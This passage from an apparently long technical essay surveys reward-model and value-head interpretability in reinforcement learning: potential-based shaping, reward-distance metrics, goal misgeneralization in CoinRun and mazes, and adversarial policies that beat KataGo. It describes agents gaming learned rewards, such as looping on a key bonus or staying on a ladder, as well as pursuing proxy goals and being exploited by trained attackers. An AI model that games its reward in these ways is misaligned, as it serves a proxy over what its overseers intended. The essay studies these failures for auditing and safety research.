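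Whether the Atari reward models relied on the displayed score depended on when the game updated it. Seaquest updates the score in the same step as the reward, so its model could predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits, and it relied mostly on the score display. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late to help, and its model relied mostly on the position of the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest model's output became very noisy, while the Breakout model's output stayed the same.

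MuZero's reward head could not use this shortcut, because it predicts the reward of a simulated step before the next screen exists. It can still pick up anything in the current situation that correlates with reward.

Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents on the faulty gridworld model, using a map with two goals, where its outputs were badly off. The agents still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The model outputs a slightly negative number when both goals are visible and about 0 when the agent covers one of them. Both values are wrong, but the output is still higher when the agent reaches a goal than when it doesn't.

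In Seaquest with the score display, an agent trained on the noisy model earned 712 points, against 1,746 for one trained on the true reward. Without the display, the figures were 540 and 934. Removing the display took away the noisy model's main feature, but the agent trained on that model did no worse relative to the one trained on the true reward.

Michaud and colleagues concluded that reward models may need different interpretability tools from policies. A saliency map treats every change in output as equally important, regardless of its effect on behavior. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes all the outputs but leaves the best actions the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes only two outputs but may change everything the agent does. The gridworld shortcut would be disastrous in a gridworld with an object that deletes all the goal blocks, because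 the agent would head straight for that object. The saliency map doesn't distinguish this case from the harmless one with two goals. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can give a false sense of security, since they may miss a real problem.

### Different rewards, same behavior

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the best behavior as it was. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one. The other important one is potential-based shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $R$ with

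$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path of $H$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the total added is $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. On an endless path the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change which path from there is best.

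The earlier example of the key and the chest can be reduced to three states: at the start without the key, holding the key, and chest open, which ends the task. Opening the chest earns 10 and nothing else earns anything. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer then shapes this reward with a potential of 5 for holding the key and 0 for the other two states. The last column shows a cruder change, in which the designer just adds 5 for picking up the key.

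| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Plain key bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Wait with the key | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Drop the key | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Open the chest | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Taking the key and opening the chest is worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$ under the shaped reward and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the original. Picking the key up and dropping it again yields $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$ under the shaped reward, so the agent gains nothing by repeating these two actions. An auditor who reads the shaped column would probably miss this and report that the agent seeks keys almost as much as chests.

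The plain bonus looks very similar but produces a different agent. Taking the key and opening the chest is now worth 14, while picking up and dropping the key forever is worth 5 every second step, or about 26 in total, so the agent never opens the chest. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this sort to added rewards that were not potential-based. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy.

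The same content can also be stored in a different part of the agent. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as a learner with the plain reward whose value estimates start at the potential. The first agent has "keys are good" in its reward function and the second has it in its initial values, but for a broad class of rules for choosing actions, an observer could not tell them apart by their behavior.

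### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If raw numbers mislead, an auditor can convert each reward function into a standard form that removes shaping and scale, then compare the results. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that works this way.

EPIC estimates each state's potential from the average reward for leaving it. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving a state by that state's potential, so the average falls by the same amount, and EPIC can subtract the shaping out. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized reward functions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. This doesn't require training an agent. In the experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do,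 including in environments not used for the comparison.

EPIC averages over all pairs of states, including jumps that cannot happen, such as going from the start straight to the open chest. A learned reward model was never trained on such a jump and may output anything for it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raised this objection and proposed a distance that uses the environment's actual transitions.

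*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and ties the distance between reward functions to regret, the return an agent loses by optimizing one reward function instead of the one it should have optimized. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small, and a large one guarantees that regret is large for some choice of policies. The paper shows that EPIC gives neither guarantee for regret as defined there. It also quotes a result that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

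One of their recipes for the standard form is easy to apply by hand. Choose any fixed policy, compute its values $V^\pi$ under the reward function in question, and replace each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma\,V^\pi(s')$$

averaged over the possible next states. For the three-state example, take the policy of fetching the key and opening the chest.

| Step | Original or shaped reward, standardized | Plain key bonus, standardized |
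|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Take the key | 0 | 0 |
| Wait with the key | −1 | −1 |
| Drop the key | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Open the chest | 0 | 0 |

The original and shaped rewards become the same column, so the distance between them is zero. The plain bonus has a different column, where the entry for dropping the key is positive, which means that dropping the key beats the policy of opening the chest. When this column and the original's are each scaled to length 1, half the distance between them is about 0.83. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a value near 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means that they rank them in almost the opposite order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that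 a distance with both of STARC's guarantees must be zero exactly when the two rankings are identical.

These tools need a reference reward to compare against. In a video game, the true reward is known and can serve as the reference. A reward model that stands in for human wishes usually has no such reference, as Michaud and colleagues point out about EPIC, yet audits matter most for these models. Collecting enough transitions is also difficult, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with comparisons when only a few of the possible transitions are available.

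The results about shaping all assume that the agent fully optimizes the new reward, but a planning agent may not do so if its value head is out of date. Suppose an engineer installs the shaped reward head in an agent whose value head still fits the original reward, and the agent looks one step ahead. The value head assigns 10 to holding the key, so waiting with the key scores $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.5$ while opening the chest scores 5, and the agent waits forever. A value head retrained on the shaped reward would assign 5 to holding the key, so waiting would score 4 and the agent would open the chest. The distance between the two reward heads is zero in both cases, but this implies the same behavior only if the value head has been fitted to the installed reward head.

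### Why a small average error can still go badly

The usual test of a reward model is its average error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues explain that a low error guarantees little once an agent optimizes the model, because optimization moves the agent to situations that the test data hardly covered. The size of the error alone is also a poor guide. If every reward is tiny, a model that gets every sign wrong still has a tiny error, even though it rewards the opposite of what was wanted.

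The dependence on coverage can be written down. Let $e(x)$ be the size of the model's error on step $x$, $D(x)$ the share of the test data that consists of $x$, and $d(x)$ the share of the optimizing agent's own steps. Then

$$\sum_x d(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{d(x)}{D(x)} \;\times\; \sum_x D(x)\,e(x)$$

The left side is the average error the agent encounters, and the last factor is the test error. The ratio in the middle measures how much more often some step occurs in the agent's behavior than in the test.

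Suppose a reward model overrates one step by 10 and makes no other errors on the test data. If that step makes up one in 10,000 test cases, the average test error is 0.001. An agent that can repeat the step will do so, and its average error will then be 10. If the agent never took any step more than 20 times as often as it appears in the test data, its average error could not exceed 0.02. A low test error is therefore good evidence about an agent that stays near the tested situations, but weak evidence about one that searches hard for high scores outside them.

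MuZero's reward head keeps learning from the agent's own play, so if it predicts too high a reward for a step and the search leads the agent to take it, the observed reward corrects the prediction. Dreamer 4's reward head learns from a fixed dataset, so its errors aren't corrected this way. Neither reward head is corrected once training has stopped and the agent enters a new environment.

### When the reward model learns value

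In goal migration, the value head treats a means as an end. A reward model trained on human choices can have the same flaw. Usually, people compare short clips of behavior and pick the better one, and the model is trained as if they preferred the clip with more reward. But people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will prefer a clip that ends with the opponent's queen captured, and the model may learn that capturing queens is rewarding in itself.

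Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, first released in April 2025, analyze how much harm this does. They call it conflation when the learned reward is, up to scale and a constant, a mixture

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

of the true reward $r$ and the optimal value $V_*$, with $\beta$ measuring the degree.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is $-1$. From there it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The right policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, receiving $-1$ at every step.

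They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ make the worst policy optimal under the learned reward. Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so moving earns about 0.97 per step. The instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's because the reward of 100 comes right after it. If just over 2% of the mixture is value, the learned reward for staying at the instrumental goal exceeds 1 per step, which beats the round trip. The agent therefore stays and collects a true reward of −1 at every step.

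The learning method can produce far more than 2%. When people compare pairs of single steps from the same state, the reward already earned cancels out, and the comparison depends only on how promising the two end states are. A learner with no term for the future has to attribute all of that to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

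Adding value to a reward causes harm when it rewards the agent for a promising state on every visit, as the plain key bonus does. Had the learner added the value as a potential, which is subtracted when the agent leaves each state, the best behavior would not have changed. According to Marklund and colleagues, the harm requires both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value, low-reward states that it can.

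The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper admits that the exact mixture is unlikely to occur in practice. The closest real case it gives is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, in which agents played Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

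An auditor who reads such a reward model will see the high number for the ladder, whereas in goal migration the reward head shows nothing. It is harder to tell whether the high number is harmless shaping or marks something the agent will get stuck on. For that, the auditor needs the standardization above or a trained agent.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had earlier proposed a way to keep the two apart during learning. Their learner fits a reward function and a value function together and assumes that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the rewards in the clip plus the value of its final state:

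$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The value term captures what the person believes about the future, so the reward term captures only what the person wants. Given two assumptions about how people's preferences relate to one another, any reward and value pair that reproduces all the person's choices provably contains a reward function that ranks outcomes as the person does. This holds even if the person's beliefs about the future are false.

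They tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. Learning slowed when the value term was larger, and sped up when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the value terms then cancel. An auditor could also compare clips with the same ending to see whether people's preference between them disappears, which would mean the preference was about what they expected to happen after the clips.

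### What the reward head is looking at

The inputs discussed so far have been screens or states that a person can recognize. A planning agent's reward head mostly takes latent states as input, and during the search these states are simulated. Its output for "key in hand" depends on how the encoder represents a key and on whether the dynamics function produces that representation when the agent would really be holding one.

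Ye and colleagues trained the EfficientZero agent with and without an extra loss that pulls each simulated latent state toward the encoding of the screen that really followed. They then froze each trained network and used a decoder, a network that redraws the screen from a latent state, to see what the latent states contained. Both versions gave recognizable pictures of the current screen. For states simulated one to five steps ahead, the version without the extra loss gave nothing recognizable. Its mean score across 26 games was also lower, at 0.88 times the human level, compared with 1.94 for the version with it.

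The reward head may have read those states correctly even though the decoder failed to picture them. MuZero-style training also fits the reward head to simulated states, which may hold the reward information in a form the decoder could not use. But the failed pictures do undermine an audit that runs only on encodings of real screens, because the search may give the reward head quite different inputs, especially on plans unlike those the agent has tried.

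Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how often a reward model scores an imagined future too highly, using a simulated robot arm on 40 household-style tasks. For each candidate sequence of up to eight commands, a video model generated a video of the imagined outcome, which the reward model scored. The simulator also ran the sequence. From that run, the researchers computed the correct score, between 0 and 1, by combining progress, correctness of the goal, handling and stability, and lowering it for unsafe motion. They built 32,000 pairs of imagined and simulated outcomes from 8,000 starting situations to train and test the models.

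The main test used a separate set of 384 situations, each with one existing command sequence and four alternatives. Choosing by predicted score replaced the existing sequence 310 times, and 219 of those replacements (71%) were worse than the original. Only 23 counted as serious overestimates, defined as a predicted score of at least 0.58, an actual score of at most 0.42, and a gap of at least 0.20. The average actual score still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost. An auditor who looked only at that average would miss that most replacements were worse.

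Kong and colleagues trained one reward model on imagined videos and another on recordings of the actual runs. The first picked the best of the five candidate command sequences 33% of the time, and the second 51%. A model given only the starting image, the instruction and the commands, with no video, managed 30%. The chosen sequences had an average actual score of 0.460 with imagined videos and 0.474 with recordings, while always choosing the best candidate would have given 0.487. Using recordings therefore removes about half of the shortfall, and the half that remains comes from the reward model.

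Kong and colleagues then trained a second network to flag scores that were likely to be too high. Of the replacements it rated in the riskiest fifth, 23% had seriously overestimated scores, compared with 2% in the safest fifth. These figures are based on only 23 cases. Rejecting risky replacements and those with a small predicted advantage left 111 replacements, 59 of which were still worse than the original. Robots trained on the sequences selected this way succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 74.2% for selection by predicted score alone and 73.3% for the existing sequences.

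The reward model in this study chose training examples but took no part in the robot's later decisions. A planner uses imagined rewards for every decision and usually compares far more than five candidates, which gives it more chances to find an overrated one. The study's basic design would carry over to an agent like MuZero. Researchers would run the same actions in the simulation and in the environment, then compare the reward head's predictions with the actual rewards.

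### Rewards that come as a running total

EfficientZero's reward head predicts a running total, so to make this comparison step by step, an auditor has to recover the single rewards by subtracting each total from the next. Suppose the agent is about to miss the ball in Pong, which costs one point, and the predicted totals over five steps are 0, −0.1, −0.4, −0.8 and −1. The differences spread the lost point over four steps, although the game takes it away in one. The spread probably reflects uncertainty about when the miss will happen, with −0.4 meaning a 40% chance that it has happened by that step. A reader could mistake it for a sign that the agent dislikes having the ball near the edge of the screen.

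Subtraction also adds noise, because each difference contains the errors of two predictions. The network that computes the total has a memory of the whole simulated path, so the difference for the same latent state can vary with how the agent reached it, and a state may have no fixed reward to read off.

Ye and colleagues had good reasons for the design. They took 100,000 steps of play from a half-trained Pong agent and used part of them to train two predictors, one for the reward at each step and one for the running total. The step-by-step predictor fitted its training data better, but on the remaining data the running-total predictor had a much smaller error five steps ahead. Without the running total, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 1.94 to 1.48 times the human level.

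## Observing agents in new situations: when value estimate and behaviour disagree

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained real agents on a problem much like the invented example of the corridor with the moved coin. They also recorded the value head's output, so we can check whether it would have predicted the agents' moves.

### Agents that run past the coin

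CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin. A program generates every level afresh, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places.

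The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the rewarded goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, the other as a device with fixed reactions to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable. For scripted paths on a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for those that led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for those that mostly wandered at random. The calculation becomes intractable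 in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis depends on watching what the agents do.

Watching an agent may not settle whether it is pursuing the coin, because an agent that simply runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. In one recorded level, it jumps against the right wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would, so the coin may have had a small influence.

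Armstrong and colleagues' paper presents a remedy, but it is a proprietary algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI, which makes it hard for others to check. As an intermediate step, the algorithm used the training levels and unrewarded recordings from levels with a moved coin to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no reward head, since the game supplied the reward. A planning agent would have to learn one from levels where the coin was always at the right end, so its reward head could match either candidate. The corridor example assumed that the reward head had learned the intended reward.

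Other tasks gave similar results. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102). The reward had not distinguished between color and shape.

Langosco and colleagues also built a version of the maze with keys and chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. They sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. This closely resembles the earlier case of the leftover key, but it is evidence only about behavior, because the researchers examined the value head in CoinRun and not in this maze. The preference for keys could have been in the policy, the value head or both.

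### A wall the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues trained all these agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method with no world model and no search. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value head's estimate. When the agent acts, it samples from the policy and doesn't use the value head. The policy and value heads share most of their network.

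The researchers fed the CoinRun value head 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, to see what it responded to. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important, since the maps didn't rule out some influence from the coin.

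They then made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times that it got there, and kept going right. In a typical episode, the value head's output peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had followed the value head, the agent would have stopped there or come back after passing through.

| | Coin moved, solid end wall | Coin moved, permeable end wall |
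|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the true reward | go to the coin | go to the coin |
| Forecast from the value head | go to the end wall | stop at the end wall |
| What the agent did | mostly ran to the end wall | went through the wall |

The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its value head assigned high value to the wall, and its policy was to move right. An auditor who inspected the value head before the test would have found that the coin barely affected its estimates, and would have correctly predicted that the agent would run to the end of the level. The same auditor would have been wrong every time about what the agent did when the wall was permeable. The value head was therefore a reliable guide to behaviour in the first kind of new situation but not in the second, even though the two differ only in whether the wall is solid.

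The training levels explain how the two heads could diverge unnoticed. Episodes ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never experienced anything beyond it. "Go right" and "go to the wall" therefore produced the same actions throughout training, and training could not correct the difference between them. Langosco and colleagues point out that the reverse could also happen, with a value head that has learned the correct values and a policy that pursues something else.

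It is uncertain how far this carries over to an agent that plans. In MuZero, a peak in the value head's output just before the wall would favor plans that stop there. The dynamics function would also have to predict what happens at a permeable wall, which it has never seen. A policy prior that strongly favors moving right would still send most simulations to the right. The policy would probably be less independent of the value estimate in a planner, but it might still be partly independent. DreamerV3 is closer to the PPO agents because it also acts without searching.

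### Tracing the value estimate to objects on the screen

Langosco and colleagues' test mostly examined how the value head's output depended on its inputs, not how the network computed it. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had earlier studied the internals of another PPO agent's network, trained on ordinary CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The coin is the only source of reward in the game, so the value head estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

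They chose a hidden layer in which the network had already detected objects. If $a$ is the list of activations in that layer and $F$ is the rest of the computation up to the value, each activation's contribution is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The method scales all the activations up from zero together, tracks how sensitive the value estimate is to each one along the way, and multiplies each average sensitivity by the activation's final size. The contributions add up exactly to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide the estimate among positions on the screen. Hilton and colleagues then grouped activations that tended to contribute together, and most groups corresponded to a recognizable object. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

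The agent failed about one level in 200, and these displays usually let the researchers work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted toward the buzzsaw it could no longer see. In another, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behavior. Both explanations are hand-picked and were made after the fact.

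In a harder test, Hilton and colleagues predicted a failure and then caused it by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received the feature for buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures barely changed. The feature therefore did what its label suggested. The edited network must still have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, since the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible. The edit shows that the agent used the feature, but because it changed a layer that feeds both heads, it doesn't show that the value head's use of the feature affected the agent's actions.

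The positive contribution of coins seems to conflict with the finding that a visible coin made no difference. Hilton and colleagues had already cautioned that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could reach that total by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Contributions measured on training levels are therefore weak evidence of what the network would do with a coin on its own. When the coin is moved, the same network also ignores it and runs to the end of the level.

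Hilton and colleagues also found that features became interpretable only when training was varied. An agent trained on just 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and its value estimate seemed to follow a memorized count of the steps remaining. Two researchers rated far more features as interpretable in agents trained on many levels, though the ratings were subjective. The coin's position never varied in any of this training, and the display was misleading on this point.

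### Go programs that lose while predicting a win

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, is an example of an agent that uses search. Like MuZero in board games, it gets no reward except the result, and its value head estimates the probability of winning. Unlike MuZero, it searches with the real rules of Go instead of a learned dynamics function, so its mistakes can't come from an inaccurate model of the board.

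Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a strong player in general. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help.

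In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate can stay high many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of games at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

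KataGo's developer, David Wu, then started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defenses. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Every defense failed against a newly trained attacker. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, adds the result for the December 2023 network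 at 65,536 visits.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
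| KataGo, May 2024, more training on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use some kind of ring. Readers can't use the table to rank the defenses, because the attackers differ and had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

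### Wrong aim or wrong estimate?

KataGo may be wrong about who is winning, or its value head may have come to favor rings of stones. The 99% forecast doesn't show which is true, because either fault would give a high value to a position with a ring and add the same hidden bonus to a plan's score.

Wu's explanation of the mistake points to a wrong estimate. A group of stones in Go survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. In a comment on the 2023 post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu defended his theory that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups with a branching shape but fails when the stones form a closed loop. When a reader objected that KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside, Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo handles such problems when there is no large loop and consistently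 fails when there is one. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer, which suggests that KataGo's convolutional network is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

Whether the estimate was wrong depends on whose play it assumes. KataGo's value head learned to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself. If neither side ever detected that a ring was in danger, a high estimate could have been correct for those games and wrong only against a new opponent. An auditor could check this by having the frozen program play both sides from ring positions and comparing the results with its estimates. Wu retrained the program using self-play from these positions, and it learned to handle them, so such games probably ended in captures often enough to contradict the old estimates.

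An agent's choices before the critical moment reveal more about its aim. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whatever else the level contained, and one kept jumping at the wall with the coin behind it. KataGo makes a ring only when an opponent lures it into doing so. If making rings were its objective, it should also make them in ordinary games, even when that lowered its chance of winning. To test this directly, an auditor would need positions where one move completes a ring and another, equally easy to find, gives a slightly better chance of winning. The papers on KataGo don't report such a test, but their results fit a program that fails to recognize the danger of a ring better than one that aims to make rings.

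Deeper search can hide either a wrong value estimate or a wrong objective, so it is not a reliable way to tell which one an agent has. KataGo lost less often with more visits, which fits the theory that looking further ahead corrects estimates but not objectives. But the agent in the corridor also turned around with a longer horizon, even though its value head still scored the wall higher.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish between goals and capabilities, and by that distinction KataGo's losses would be closer to failures of capability. They note that their framework doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents. A two-player game like Go illustrates the difficulty, because KataGo plays superbly by every ordinary measure and the situations in which it fails rarely arise unless an opponent seeks them out.

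### How often training must separate the goal from the proxy

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might learn a proxy. The proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or it may occur more often, as keys did in the maze with chests. They also tested how much contrary evidence is needed to prevent this. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and more randomization increased the rate further. The proxy was more persistent in a maze where cheese had always been in the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

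*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may not be enough. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. In all other levels, any policy that is perfect for the proxy also earns the best possible true return.

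If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. This policy can fall short by more than $\beta C$ in deployment. When 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a training score within 0.01 of the maximum doesn't rule out an agent that ignores the true goal completely. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on what the network learns easily.

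Their alternative is to train for the smallest worst-case regret. The regret $G(\pi;\theta)$ of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the best possible return there minus the return the policy earns. In the basic theorem the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal then satisfies

$$G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every level } \theta, \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_\theta \Lambda(\theta)\,G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

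for any mix of levels $\Lambda$ that deployment might bring. The rarity of a level in the original training data no longer matters, because an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep returning to it until the agent improves.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find every important level and the reward is correct on those levels. The Go results show that the first condition is hard to meet. Tseng and colleagues used a similar idea in nine rounds of attack and defense, playing 18% of the training games against the latest attacker, and a new attacker could still beat the defense. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses. The 2% result from CoinRun came from an easier test, because the test levels used the same random placement as the 2% of training levels and nobody searched for the worst case.

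Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their approach with PPO agents in three grid mazes, varying the percentage of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the mazes, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it, so a percentage that is enough for one task may not be enough for another.

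Methods that favored high-regret levels usually did better. In the maze with the corner, all of them produced the intended behavior when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, which also made edited copies of useful levels, worked in every maze at every nonzero share tested, provided it had access to the best possible return for each level. When there were no distinguishing levels, a method could succeed only if it could create some by editing.

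The weak point is the best possible return, which usually can't be computed outside a small maze. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has earned in the level. In the maze with keys and chests, this estimate failed badly, and the flexible method did worse than ordinary training. A level with many keys and few chests seldom yields a high return by chance, so the agent's best past return there was low and its estimated regret was too small. The method therefore passed over the levels that would have exposed the preference for keys. An auditor who used the same estimate to search for revealing situations could miss them too.

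## Changing the reward and watching whether choices follow

The experiments with moved coins and altered mazes changed the agent's surroundings but not the reward rule. An experimenter can also keep the surroundings the same and change the rewards. If an agent plans from its knowledge of rewards, its choices should follow the change, whereas an agent that relies on values it stored earlier will choose as before until new experience corrects them.

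### Devalued food and two-step choices

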